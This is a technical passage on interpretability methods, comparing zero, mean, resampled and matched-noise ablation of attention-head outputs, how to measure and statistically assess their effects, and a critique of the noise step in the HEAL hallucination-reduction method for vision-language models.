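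The effects of resampling and of the number of prompts may have the same cause. An average over $n$ prompts differs from the true mean by a random error with covariance $\Sigma/n$. A resampled output is the case $n = 1$, and the error nearly disappears when $n$ is large. In both experiments, replacements with less random variation scored higher. Matched noise has covariance $\Sigma$, like a resampled output, so it would probably give a score near the lower end of these scores.

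Some of the disagreement is about what counts as part of the task. The same researchers examined a tiny transformer whose weights came from a compiler rather than training, so they knew exactly how it worked. At each position, it outputs the proportion of earlier characters that are an "x". One connection, from the input to an attention head, matters only because it carries the head's current position, which is the same in every text. Zero ablation removes this information, so the connection is counted as part of the circuit, but resampling substitutes a value from another text that contains the same position, so the connection seems unnecessary.

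Three automatic circuit-finding methods had seemed to fail on this model. They used resampling, or approximated it, but they were scored against an answer key based on replacing activations with zeros. When the researchers used a key based on resampling instead, all three methods recovered the circuit perfectly.

Two experimenters could both report using matched noise and draw opposite conclusions about this connection, depending on how they computed the moments. If they computed them separately for each position, the part that encodes position has no variance, so the noise reproduces it and the connection seems unnecessary. Noise with moments pooled over positions scrambles the position, which makes the connection seem essential.

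Constant contributions also occur outside toy models. Before selecting their mathematics heads, Bair and colleagues set aside a few "universal" heads, which damaged many unrelated tasks when zeroed. One of these, in the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, directs almost all of its attention to the start marker. Zeroing it lowered scores by 47 points on programming tests and 13 on general language tasks. By the head formula, a head that attends only to the start marker writes nearly the same vector at every position of every text. If this head behaves that way, replacing its output with its mean or with matched noise should do little damage, because the mean would preserve that vector and the noise would vary little around it. This is a prediction, because Bair and colleagues report mean ablation only for the mathematics heads.

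Many studies only replace outputs with zeros, which leaves this kind of explanation open. Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, looked for heads that become active when a model learns to reason step by step. They zeroed between five and ten of these heads at a time in two models trained on the output of a larger reasoning model. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, fell from 30.0 to 26.6, a difference of one problem out of 30. In the 7-billion-parameter model, it rose from 40.0 to 53.3.

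Zeroing the heads that the researchers had identified with trivia questions had a much larger effect. In the smaller model, it reduced the scores on all four reasoning benchmarks to exactly zero. These heads may supply information that every benchmark requires, or they may write a constant that later layers depend on. Replacing their outputs with means or matched noise would help distinguish these explanations, although the noise's random variation could also hurt performance.

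### Swapping in another output, minus deleting it

In *Beyond Importance*, Guo, Du and Chen (2026) use differences between the effects of replacement methods to distinguish two reasons a component might matter. It may carry specific content, such as a fact about the person in the prompt, or the computation may need some value from it whatever the prompt is. They expect a wrong value to do more harm than a missing one in the first case, and less harm in the second.

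Their experiments treat each attention layer and each MLP as one component and overwrite its output only at the last token. For each prompt they record the margin $Y$, the score of the right answer minus the score of a wrong one. They then run the prompt twice more, once with the component's output from another prompt (a swap) and once with zeros. For each replacement they compute

$$S = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(Y_{\text{intact}} - Y_{\text{replaced}})^2\big]}{2\operatorname{Var}(Y_{\text{intact}})}.$$

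If a replacement turned the margin into that of an unrelated prompt, the expected squared difference would be $2\operatorname{Var}(Y)$, so $S$ would be 1. When $S$ is above 1, the replacement changed the margin by more than this, and the researchers exclude the case as unreliable. They measure content by the difference $\delta = S_{\text{swap}} - S_{\text{zero}}$.

On factual questions in GPT-2 small, the swap-based method ranked the first MLP highest of the model's 24 components, while zero ablation ranked it ninth. For example, the model's top answer to "Yahoo! Tech is owned by" was "Yahoo", which fell to 95th place when the MLP's output was replaced with its output from "Cologne Carnival can be found in". Over 500 pairs of prompts, the swap score was 2.31 times the zero score, and $\delta$ was 0.103.

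On the Mary-and-John task, the same MLP had a negative $\delta$, and the tenth and eleventh attention layers had the largest positive values. The sign of a component's $\delta$ can therefore change with the task. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a larger model, the leading component for factual questions was the first attention layer instead of an MLP.

Guo and colleagues also checked whether their ranking picks better components to keep than zero ablation does. They kept two of the 24 components, zeroed the other 22, and tested the model on factual questions. Accuracy was 70.0% with the top two by their ranking (the first MLP and the tenth attention layer) and 57.4% with the top two by zero ablation.

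What does a positive $\delta$ actually establish? Suppose that the linear readout applies and that the other prompt is an independent random choice. Subtracting the squared error for zeros from the swap's $2w^\top\Sigma w$ then gives

$$2\operatorname{Var}(Y)\,\delta = w^\top\Sigma w - (w^\top\mu)^2.$$

The sign depends on whether the part of the output that later layers use varies by more than its average offset. For a component with a variance of 1, the right-hand side is $1 - 9 = -8$ if the offset is 3 and $+1$ if there is no offset. Guo and colleagues derive a related result from a model in which each output is the sum of a content part and a supporting part.

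In this linear case, matched noise would give exactly the same $\delta$ as an independent swap because it has the same mean and covariance. But the noise contains no content from any other prompt, so a positive $\delta$ alone can't show that such content caused the damage. Adding matched noise to the experiment would test this directly. If the swap did more damage than the noise, the cause would have to be something about real outputs beyond their mean and covariance.

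Their choice of prompts also complicates the measure. To keep replacements realistic, they took each one from the ten prompts most similar to the original in margin and in how much each layer contributed to the answer. Similar prompts may share some of the content being tested. If the used signals of the two prompts have a correlation of 0.5, the swap error falls to $w^\top\Sigma w$, and $\delta$ can't be positive no matter how much content the component carries.

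The best evidence for content comes from a further experiment in which they controlled what the two prompts had in common. Factual prompts have a subject and a relation, as in "X is a citizen of" or "X performs". The swap scores depended strongly on which of these the prompts shared:

| Component | Nothing shared | Same relation | Same subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| First MLP | 0.214 | 0.081 | 0.172 |
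| Tenth attention layer | 0.067 | little change | 0.014 |

Swapping in the output from a prompt with the same relation did much less harm at the MLP, so the MLP's output evidently carries information about the relation. The attention layer's output carries information about the subject, which fits its known role in retrieving facts. Ordinary matched noise can't distinguish these two kinds of information. An experimenter could test for relation information by computing the noise's moments from prompts that share a relation, so that the mean preserves it, and comparing the damage with that from noise based on all prompts. The same procedure would work for subjects.

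The effect of the early MLP swap also depended heavily on later layers. When the researchers held the late attention layers and MLPs at their original outputs, 82% of the change in the margin disappeared. Most of the damage therefore came from later components processing the wrong input, and only a small part reached the output directly. The same would presumably hold for noise in an early layer.

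### Predicting disagreement from the mean and variance

In the linear case, a single ratio determines how far zeros and means disagree:

$$\kappa = \frac{(w^\top\mu)^2}{w^\top\Sigma w}.$$

It compares the squared average of the signal that later layers use with the signal's variance. Zeros leave $1 + \kappa$ times the error that the mean leaves. Full-covariance noise always leaves twice the mean's error, so its position relative to zeros changes:

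| Signal that later layers use | $\kappa$ | Mean | Matched noise | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centred on zero | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Offset of one standard deviation | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Offset of three standard deviations | 9 | 1 | 2 | 10 |

Judging by accuracy, the mathematics heads in Llama fit the pattern in the first row. A head that always attends to the start marker would be a more extreme case than the last row, because its output hardly varies. Published zero-ablation results are therefore a reasonable guide to mean ablation for heads that copy or compare particular words, but a poor guide for heads with nearly constant output. They are a rougher guide to matched noise for both kinds of head.

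The readout $w$ is usually unknown. An experimenter who has already estimated $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ for the noise can compute $\|\mu\|^2/\operatorname{tr}\Sigma$ instead. This ratio weights all directions equally, so a large offset in a direction that doesn't affect later layers would inflate it. Estimating $w$ with the gradient of the loss with respect to the output is better, though the gradient changes from text to text. The ratio also depends on the choice of reference texts.

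This reasoning fails for the first MLP of GPT-2 small. When Guo and colleagues repeated their comparison with means in place of zeros, the difference between swap and mean was 0.067, smaller than the 0.103 between swap and zero. The swaps were the same in both comparisons, so the mean must have changed the margin more than zeros did (the scores are about 0.11 and 0.08). In a linear model, the error from zeros can never be smaller than the error from the mean, whatever the value of $\kappa$. Later layers must therefore respond nonlinearly to this MLP's output, and its mean and variance would not have predicted which replacement did more damage.

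## From noisy runs to an estimate of contribution

After replacing an attention output with matched noise, the experimenter must decide where to measure the change. Measurements near the layer and measurements of the model's final answer can give opposite results.

### Where to measure the change

Comparing the residual stream just after the layer in the intact and noisy runs is more useful than measuring the distance between the noise and the output it replaced, which is a poor guide to damage. The comparison can use the distance between the two residual vectors or their cosine, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. HEAL, a method for finding redundant heads in vision-language models, also uses a cosine score. One reason to prefer the cosine is that, in the layer 18 experiments in *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026), changing only an activation's length altered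 the final predictions about a tenth as much as changing only its direction.

Other measures use the predictions themselves. The KL divergence compares the intact model's distribution over next tokens, $p$, with the noisy model's, $q$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_t p(t)\,\log\frac{p(t)}{q(t)}.$$

It doesn't require a correct answer, unlike the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct token. Accuracy measures only how often the model gives the correct answer the highest probability.

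A small example shows how much these measures can differ. Suppose the stream has two coordinates and the correct answer is "yes". Later layers use only the first coordinate, which they multiply by 40 to get the score of "yes" minus the score of "no". The intact stream is $(0.1, 8)$, so "yes" scores 4 higher than "no" and has a probability of 0.98.

| Stream in the noisy run | Cosine with intact stream | Probability of "yes" | KL divergence | Rise in loss |
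|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(0.1, -8)$ | −1.00 | 0.98 | 0 | 0 |
| $(-0.1, 8)$ | 1.00 | 0.02 | 3.86 | 4.00 |
| $(0.02, 8)$ | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.30 | 0.35 |

In the first row, the stream points in nearly the opposite direction, but the prediction is the same. In the second, the answer flips even though the stream changes too little to affect the rounded cosine. In the third, the model is clearly less confident, but accuracy would not change because "yes" is still the predicted answer.

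Real models show both kinds of mismatch. In *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026) scored whole transformer layers by one minus the cosine between the vectors entering and leaving them. Layer 16 of the language model OLMo had a very low score, yet removing it lowered accuracy by an average of 66% over ten datasets. They attribute this to a snowball effect, in which later layers amplify a small change. They also prove that a transformer with perfect accuracy can drop to zero accuracy when it loses its lowest-scoring layer. In the middle layers, the correlation between the score and the damage from removing a layer had a magnitude of 0.46 in Pythia, 0.23 in Mistral and 0.15 in OLMo.

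*Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026) reports the opposite mismatch in Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene-activity data from single cells. Zeroing the heads whose attention best matched known gene regulation changed the model's output scores 23 times as much as zeroing random heads did. But the model's score for predicting which genes respond to an intervention stayed between 0.701 and 0.704, where 0.5 is chance. Zeroing 20 random heads lowered it to 0.697, a small but statistically significant drop. The measurements inside the model were still useful because they showed that the ablation had taken effect.

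Hinostroza and colleagues recommend accuracy as the measure of a layer's importance. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer continuous measures when searching for important components, because many components contribute a little and few determine on their own whether an answer is correct. In Huang's experiments, GPT-2 small answered none of the arithmetic questions correctly, so no ablation could lower its accuracy. It completed 99.5% of the copying prompts correctly, so its confidence could drop sharply without affecting accuracy. The log-probability of the correct answer could still rise or fall in both tasks.

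The change in loss also shows whether an intervention helped or hurt the model's predictions, which the KL divergence does not. Removing layer 23 of Mistral raised accuracy by about 25% on a mathematics dataset and lowered it by about 6% on a programming one, but the KL divergence would have been positive for both. For a noise experiment on ordinary text, the loss on the correct tokens is probably the best main measure. The KL divergence is a useful addition because it also reflects probability moving from one wrong answer to another.

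### Draws and texts

A single noisy run may happen to use an unusually harmful or harmless draw. Suppose four draws on the same text raise the loss by 0.30, 0.10, 0.50 and 0.10. The mean is 0.25. The squared deviations from it add up to 0.11, so the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.11/3} = 0.19$, and the standard error of the mean is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{0.19}{\sqrt{4}} \approx 0.10.$$

If the draws are roughly normal, a 95% confidence interval based on only four of them extends 3.18 standard errors either side of the mean, not the usual 1.96. Here the interval is about −0.05 to 0.55, which includes zero, so four runs aren't enough to establish that the noise does any harm.

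This standard error applies only to that text. For an average over $n$ texts with $m$ separate draws each, the variation between texts also matters:

$$\mathrm{SE}^2 = \frac{1}{n}\left(\sigma^2_{\text{text}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{draw}}}{m}\right).$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{text}}$ is the variance of the true average effect across texts, and $\sigma^2_{\text{draw}}$ is the typical variance between noise draws on the same text. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) splits the variance of benchmark scores in the same way, with repeated answers to a question in place of noise draws.

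If the standard deviation is 0.30 between texts and 0.19 between draws, 100 texts with one draw each give a standard error of 0.036. Four draws per text reduce it only to 0.031, and no number of draws can bring it below 0.030. Using 400 different texts with one draw each also takes 400 noisy runs, but gives 0.018. Adding texts reduces the error from both sources, so it is usually better than adding draws. Extra draws are worthwhile if texts are scarce or if draws vary much more than texts do. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that the second condition was common for benchmarks, where variation between a model's repeated answers usually exceeded variation between questions. Two draws per text are enough to estimate both variances for a given layer.

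The formula assumes that each text gets its own random draw of noise. If a fixed random seed gives all texts the same noise, averaging over more texts won't remove the effect of that particular draw. Tokens from the same text aren't independent observations, so the experimenter should average the loss within each text before computing the standard error.

An ablation effect is already a paired comparison, because both runs use the same text and the text's general difficulty cancels out. Comparisons between two layers should share texts for the same reason. In Wang's example, which uses a benchmark of 164 programming problems, the standard error of the difference between two models is 6 percentage points without pairing, 4 with pairing, and 1 to 2 when repeated answers are also averaged.

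Variation between texts can be large even within a narrow task. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, computed the exact effects of connections in GPT-2 small on individual Mary-and-John prompts and found that the same connection's effect varied widely between prompts. They recommend the bootstrap, which resamples the texts with replacement and repeats the whole analysis to see how much its conclusions change.

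Splitting the texts in half and comparing the two rankings is a simpler check. Huang's ranking of 144 heads on the copying task was almost the same in both halves, with a correlation of 0.974. In *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery*, Basavaraj and Kumar (2026) ran a similar check on encyclopedia text, removing one direction from each head's output, and found correlations of 0.80 in GPT-2, 0.53 in Pythia-410M and 0.42 in Pythia-160M. Removing one direction is a milder edit than replacing a whole output, so its effects are probably harder to measure. Still, a ranking of heads from 64 ordinary documents can be unreliable.

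### Averaging losses or averaging predictions

There are two ways to combine several draws on the same text, and they give different numbers. Suppose the correct answer has a probability of 0.9 under one draw and 0.1 under another. The losses are 0.11 and 2.30, with an average of 1.20. If the experimenter averages the probabilities first, the result is 0.5, for a loss of 0.69. The negative logarithm is convex, so Jensen's inequality fixes the order of the two results:

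$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} -\log p_j \;\geq\; -\log\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} p_j\right).$$

They are equal only if every draw gives the correct answer the same probability.

The average loss measures how badly the model does on a typical noisy run. This is the usual ablation effect, and the quantity used in Li and Janson's proof that no total ablation does less damage than the optimal constant. The loss of the averaged prediction measures how well the model does when its predictions are averaged over many noise draws, so that opposite errors cancel. In the toy model where a head writes $+1$ for "yes" and $-1$ for "no", the average loss under matched noise was 1.75. Averaging the predictions over many draws gives each answer a probability of one half and a loss of 0.69, the same as mean ablation. This second measure removes the damage from confident errors on individual draws, but it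 describes an ensemble of noisy models that nobody runs in practice.

Averaging a linear measure over noisy runs can hide the effect of the noise entirely. Heimersheim and Nanda generally put the most trust in the logit difference, the right answer's score minus the wrong answer's. If later layers are roughly linear, noise raises and lowers this difference equally often, and its average is the same as under mean ablation. In the toy model the average is zero for both, even though individual noisy runs often score the wrong answer well above the right one. An experimenter who uses the logit difference with matched noise should also report how much it varies between draws.

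### Matched controls

A rise in loss of 0.25 is hard to interpret without knowing what a similar disturbance elsewhere would do. For individual heads, the standard control is to ablate random heads from the same layers. In *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder*, Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues (2026) selected four heads in an image model that seemed to carry information about gender. When they replaced those heads' outputs with means, a measure of gender bias in the model's guesses about people's occupations fell by 0.019. They also ablated ten random sets of four heads from the same layers, one set at a time, and the measure was unchanged on average, with a standard deviation of 0.002. This rules out the explanation that removing any four heads at that depth would reduce the bias.

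But Yasser and colleagues had set their selection thresholds using the same bias measure on the same images, which could exaggerate the effect of the chosen heads. Huang avoided this by selecting five heads on half of the prompts and testing them on the other half. Ablating one of them worsened predictions by 0.412 nats on average, compared with 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for heads from the same layers. None of 1,000 random sets of either kind matched the chosen five. Huang also checked whether the chosen heads mattered more for copying than for arithmetic, but in a larger rerun chance could explain their advantage ($p = 0.274$). The control had ruled out a lucky selection, but the heads might matter for predictions in general rather than for copying in particular.

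One random set of control heads is not enough, because results can vary widely between sets. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) first used a single random set, then repeated the test with eight more. On OLMoE, the results had a standard deviation of 3.49 points and a range of about 12. Matching by layer can also fail when the heads under study fill most of a layer. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026), 222 of the 443 control heads for Pythia-2.8B belonged to the group being tested, so the researchers added a control of the same size from outside that group.

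A random direction is the natural control for an edit that removes one direction. Basavaraj and Kumar trained small language models that could learn to remove, from each head's output, the component along the current token's own value vector. Over eight matched training runs, this lowered the loss by 0.0029 nats. The same kind of edit with a fixed random direction raised the loss by 0.0011 nats, which was not significant ($p = 0.197$). The benefit therefore didn't come from removing an arbitrary direction, but the two edits could remove different amounts, so the comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of direction from that of size.

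In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) matched the size of the disturbance much more closely. To identify backup heads, they removed three heads from the Mary-and-John circuit and looked for others that became more important. As a control, they searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the original three in depth, damage to the task and change in the output distribution. Removing the original three identified the known backups with a score of about 0.94, where 0.5 is chance. The matched sets averaged about 0.40, so a strong disturbance alone was evidently not enough to reveal the backups.

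An attention layer has no other attention layer at the same depth to serve as a control, so the experimenter can instead keep the real output and add zero-mean noise to it. If the noise has covariance $2\Sigma$, it moves the output as far in expected squared distance as matched-noise replacement does. The average loss in the toy model is 0.89 with added noise and 1.75 with replacement. If the two losses were equal in a real model, the layer's measured effect could simply reflect sensitivity to any disturbance of that size, but a higher loss from replacement can't be explained by size alone.

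### One layer or several at once

Effects measured one layer at a time don't generally add up to the effect of ablating the layers together. For two components, the difference is called their interaction:

$$I_{12} = \Delta_{12} - \Delta_1 - \Delta_2.$$

The interaction is positive if two layers are interchangeable, because only ablating both does any damage. It is negative if the second layer only passes on what the first provides, because ablating either one causes the full damage and ablating the other as well adds nothing.

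Gong and colleagues measured a large positive interaction with zero ablation in GPT-2 small. Before any heads were removed, the correct name's lead over the wrong name was 2.57. Removing three heads that supply the correct name lowered this lead by 0.28, and removing eight backup heads lowered it by 0.30. Removing all eleven lowered it by 1.30, nearly twice the sum of the single-head effects, 0.67. The effects of removing a random set of the same size were roughly additive. The main reason for the large interaction is self-repair by the backup heads.

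Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Accordion*, found large negative interactions in a language model that runs some of its layers twice. They removed what the second pass added to the residual stream and measured the rise in loss, in thousandths of a nat per token:

| Second passes removed | Sum of single-layer effects | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|
| Layers 10, 11 and 12 | 19.79 | 3.61 |
| Layers 7, 11 and 15 | 16.32 | 16.49 |

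The effects of removing widely spaced layers were almost additive, but neighbouring layers interacted strongly. Removing only the attention outputs from all twelve second passes degraded performance by 16.9, close to the 15.5 obtained by summing the single-layer effects. Removing only the MLP outputs degraded it by 38.2, but removing both kinds degraded it by just 13.4, probably because the model had also been trained to run without any second passes. Ordinary transformers are not trained this way, so the size of these interactions may not carry over to them.

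Effects can also cancel within a layer. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) examined a model that used names as a shortcut to its answers. Blocking attention to the name in layer 16 alone lowered shortcut use by 41.2 points, but replacing the outputs of all 16 heads in that layer with their means lowered it by less than five. The layer contained some of the heads that most strongly promoted the name-based answer and some that most strongly suppressed it, so their effects probably largely cancelled when all were replaced. Replacing a whole layer's output with matched noise could miss opposing heads in the same way.

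Even in a linear model, the errors from replacing layers one at a time may not add up to the error from replacing them together. Suppose two layers each contribute a signal with variance 1, later layers use the sum, and the damage is measured as squared error. Replacing one layer's signal with matched noise gives an error of 2. Replacing both with independent noise gives an error of $4 + 2c$, where $c$ is the covariance of the two real signals, so the errors add only when $c = 0$. If the signals reinforce each other with $c = 0.8$, the joint error is 5.6, and if they partly cancel with $c = -0.8$, it is 2.4. The single-layer errors sum to 4 in both cases, so they can't be treated as shares of a total. Measuring what several attention layers contribute together requires replacing all their outputs in the same run.

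## An application: finding redundant heads in vision-language models

Qin and colleagues apply matched noise to single heads as the first step of HEAL, a method for reducing hallucinations in vision-language models. In these models, an encoder turns an image into visual tokens, and a language model processes them together with the text tokens to generate an answer. A hallucination is typically an object mentioned in the answer but absent from the image. HEAL adjusts certain heads while the model generates its answer, and the noise step is meant to exclude heads that contribute almost nothing.

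### How a head gets its label

HEAL looks only at the position where the model is currently producing a token. Let $y$ be the residual stream there, just after the intact layer's attention output has joined it. For each head $i$, HEAL replaces the head's output with Gaussian noise before the multiplication by $W_O$ and leaves the other heads alone, which gives a noisy version $\tilde{y}_i$. The head's score is

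$$I_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 - \cos(y, \tilde{y}_i)\big).$$

The score is 0 if the noise leaves the direction of the stream unchanged and 0.5 if it rotates it by 90 degrees. HEAL then labels a head redundant if its score is more than three standard deviations below the mean score in its layer. The procedure takes little compute because no later layer has to run again. One batched multiplication produces the noisy versions for all the heads in a layer, and HEAL updates the labels only every ten tokens.

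If the noise changes the stream by a small vector $\delta$, the score is approximately $\|\delta_\perp\|^2 / 4\|y\|^2$, where $\delta_\perp$ is the part of $\delta$ perpendicular to $y$. Suppose a head's contribution is perpendicular to the rest of the stream and 5% as long. Replacing it with zeros gives a score of about 0.0006, and replacing it with noise of the same length, perpendicular to both the contribution and the rest of the stream, gives about 0.0012. The score therefore mostly measures how large the head's contribution is relative to the stream.

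It also depends on what the noise's mean and variance are computed from. Qin and colleagues appear to use the single-vector recipe, so the noise has roughly the same length as the output it replaces.

Noise matched to a single output vector is small whenever the head's output is small at the current token. If a head's output usually has length 10 but has length 0.1 at this token, single-vector noise would also have a length of about 0.1. It would barely change the residual stream, so the head would get a very low score. Noise matched to the dataset moments would have a length of about 10 and give the head a high score. Under the single-vector recipe, then, "redundant" mostly means that the head's output is small at the current token. This suits a method that adjusts heads during generation, but it doesn't show whether the head matters elsewhere.

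Scores can't be negative, so if the standard deviation of a layer's scores exceeds a third of their mean, the cut-off is below zero and no head in that layer can be classed as redundant. For example, if 31 heads score 0.01 and one scores 0, the cut-off is about 0.004 and the head at 0 is classed as redundant. If one of the other heads scores 0.05 instead, the cut-off drops to about −0.011 and the head at 0 is no longer classed as redundant.

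### Correcting the remaining heads

HEAL next estimates how much each remaining head relies on the image and on the text. It compares the head's output on the real input with its output when noise masks the visual tokens, the text tokens or both. Heads that rely substantially on both are "synergy heads". In these heads, Qin and colleagues measured a ratio of visual to language information of 0.43 to 0.54 when the model wrote correct tokens, and 0.28 to 0.62 when it hallucinated.

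HEAL restores the balance by rescaling the value vectors. For the second ratio and a target of equal shares, it multiplies the values of visual tokens by about 1.61 and those of text tokens by about 0.73. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, the share of captions with a hallucinated object fell from 51.0% to 36.9%. The captions stayed almost as long, so the drop wasn't simply due to shorter captions.

This improvement is evidence for the rescaling. Whether the noise step picks out the right heads is a separate matter.

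### Swapping the noise for something else

Qin and colleagues tested the noise step by trying other replacements. They took 50 image–caption pairs, about 9,000 tokens, from LLaVA-NeXT-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. For every token, they used each replacement to label each head redundant or non-redundant, and counted how often the label matched the one from Gaussian noise. They also ran the full method on LLaVA-1.5-7B with each replacement and measured its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, on POPE, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in an image.

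| Replacement for the head's output | Same label as with Gaussian noise (%) | POPE F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 100 (by definition) | 87.84 |
| Zeros | 95.25 | 87.73 |
| Uniform noise | 96.31 | 87.69 |
| Cauchy noise | 97.46 | 87.81 |
| Output from another sample | 96.97 | 87.75 |
| No intervention | – | 86.89 |

(A separate test varied the noise that masks the visual and text tokens. Agreement there ranged from 92.13% to 95.36%, but that noise corrupts the input, so the figures don't concern the replacement of attention outputs.)

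Qin and colleagues conclude that the choice of distribution hardly affects which heads count as redundant. Some of the agreement between distributions follows from the scoring rule. For small changes, the expected score depends only on the mean and covariance of the replacement, so uniform noise should give the same expected scores as Gaussian noise with the same mean and covariance. Replacing a head's output with zeros should roughly halve every score if the output matrix acts on the real output much as it would on a random vector. Halving all the scores in a layer also halves the cut-off, so the labels stay the same.

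The labels can still differ because the length of the noise varies from draw to draw, which can move a head near the cut-off across it. A second set of Gaussian draws would show how much disagreement this variation causes on its own, but the study doesn't include one. If two sets of Gaussian labels agreed only 97% of the time, for example, the 96.31% agreement for uniform noise would show almost no effect of the distribution.

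### Agreement when one label is rare

High agreement is easy to reach when nearly every head gets the same label. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two examiners checked the left eyes of 60 dogs to decide whether each dog was fit for breeding. They agreed on 53 dogs, or 88%. But one examiner rejected two dogs and the other rejected seven, and only one dog was rejected by both. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was only 0.18.

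How rare is the redundant label? Qin and colleagues justify the cut-off by saying that the scores are approximately normal. In a normal distribution, 0.13% of values lie more than three standard deviations below the mean. That is between one and two heads per token in a model like LLaVA-1.5-7B, which has 1,024 heads. (The expected number is lower still, because each layer's mean and standard deviation come from the same 32 scores.)

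The agreement figures don't fit the 0.13% of redundant heads that a normal distribution predicts. If two replacements each labelled 0.13% of heads redundant, their labels would differ for at most 0.27% of heads. The labels from zeros and Gaussian noise differed for 4.75%. Each of those heads was labelled redundant by one of the two methods, so at least one method must have labelled 2.4% or more of the heads redundant, about 18 times the predicted share. Even for Cauchy noise, which had the highest agreement, the same reasoning gives at least 1.3% for one of the two methods.

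The overlap between the two sets of redundant heads depends on how large they were. If zeros and Gaussian noise labelled equal shares, an agreement of 95.25% has these consequences:

| Heads each replacement labels redundant | Share of those heads on which the other agrees |
|---|---|
| 2.4% | None |
| 5% | About half |
| 10% | About three quarters |

The last row is a mathematical limit. In any distribution, at most a tenth of the values can lie three or more standard deviations below the mean. The two replacements, zeros and noise, could therefore lead to entirely different heads being selected and still give 95.25% agreement, so this figure doesn't show that the selections were nearly the same. Reporting the number of redundant heads for each replacement, and the overlap, would show how similar they were.

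To support the assumption of normality, Qin and colleagues applied the Lilliefors test to the scores and found p-values above 0.05 in almost all cases. This is weak support when a layer has few heads, because the test can miss departures from normality in small samples. Midway and White (2025), in *Testing for normality in regression models*, ran the test on simulated data that were roughly bell-shaped but cut off at both ends. These data passed 95% of the time with 20 values and 91% with 50, a range that includes the sample size for a layer of 32 heads. The test does catch large departures, since strongly skewed data passed 21% of the time with 20 values and never with 50.

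The Lilliefors test is poor at detecting departures from normality in the tail, where HEAL's cut-off lies. It measures the largest gap between the observed and the normal cumulative distributions. An extra 2% of heads far below the mean opens a gap of about 0.02, but with 32 scores the test rejects normality only if the gap is roughly 0.16 or more. The scores could easily pass and still have far too many values below the cut-off.

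Another of the study's checks suggests that they do. Qin and colleagues transformed the scores to bring them closer to a normal distribution and relabelled the heads, and 98.25% of the labels stayed the same. If the transformation worked, only about 0.13% of heads should have been redundant afterwards. Most of the 1.75% that changed must then have been redundant before, so the original share of redundant heads was at least 1.6%.

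Cauchy noise, the least suitable distribution, may have agreed best with Gaussian noise because it labelled almost no heads redundant. A Cauchy distribution has such heavy tails that it has no mean or variance, so the noise can't be matched in the usual sense, and some draws are enormous. One such draw can give a head a score near 0.5 while its neighbours score 0.001. The standard deviation then rises enough to push the cut-off below zero, and no head in the layer is labelled redundant. If this happened in most layers and Gaussian noise labelled 2.5% of heads redundant, the two would still agree on about 97.5% of heads. This explanation is a guess, because the study doesn't give the scale of the Cauchy noise.

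### Whether the filter improves the answers

The F1 scores could in principle show that the noise step is useful, whatever the labels look like. The score was 86.89 without the intervention and about a point higher with any of the replacements. Qin and colleagues take this as evidence that the step works because it intervenes at all, not because of the particular distribution.

Their test of the cut-off contradicts this. They varied the number of standard deviations below the mean at which a head becomes redundant:

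| Standard deviations below the mean | POPE F1 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 86.97 |
| 2 | 87.21 |
| 3 | 87.84 |
| Infinitely many | 87.89 |

With an infinite coefficient, no head can count as redundant, so HEAL excludes nothing at this step. This should give the same score as skipping the noise intervention, yet the score is 87.89 in one test and 86.89 in the other. The two numbers differ by a single digit, so one may be a misprint. The "no intervention" test may also leave out something else that the paper doesn't describe.

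The higher number fits the rest of the table better, since the score rises steadily as the filter excludes fewer heads. If it is right, the filter doesn't help on POPE, and the different replacements score close together because the labels hardly matter. If the lower number is right, the filter raises the score by about a point with every replacement. Rerunning both settings would show which number is right.

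The differences between the replacements are too small to rank them. The five scores lie within 0.15 points of each other, while Qin and colleagues report a spread of ±0.3 for HEAL's F1 in their main comparison. In a set of 3,000 questions, 0.15 points is about four or five answers, and POPE's answer key has more wrong labels than that. Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *RePOPE*, checked the labels for its 500 images by hand and found that 9.3% of the "yes" labels and 1.7% of the "no" labels were wrong. After they corrected these and dropped the ambiguous questions, the model with the best average F1 fell to tenth place out of 17.

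### From the layer's output to the model's answer

HEAL leaves the heads it labels redundant out of its corrections, but they stay in the model and work as before. A wrong label therefore does little harm, and even a reliable gain on POPE wouldn't show that the model could work without these heads.

The score can't show this either, because it is measured at the layer's output. One advantage of measuring there is that later layers haven't responded to the noise, so self-repair can't hide a head's direct contribution. But a small rotation of the residual stream can still change the model's answer.

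Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, measured each head's effect on the answer instead. They zeroed each of the 1,024 heads of LLaVA-1.5-7B in turn and recorded how much the probability of hallucinated words fell. They then subtracted the effect on the other words, because corrections based on hallucinated words alone worked poorly. They report similar results with mean ablation. HEAL's cosine score can't distinguish a head that supports hallucinations from one that supports correct words, since both may rotate the stream by the same amount.

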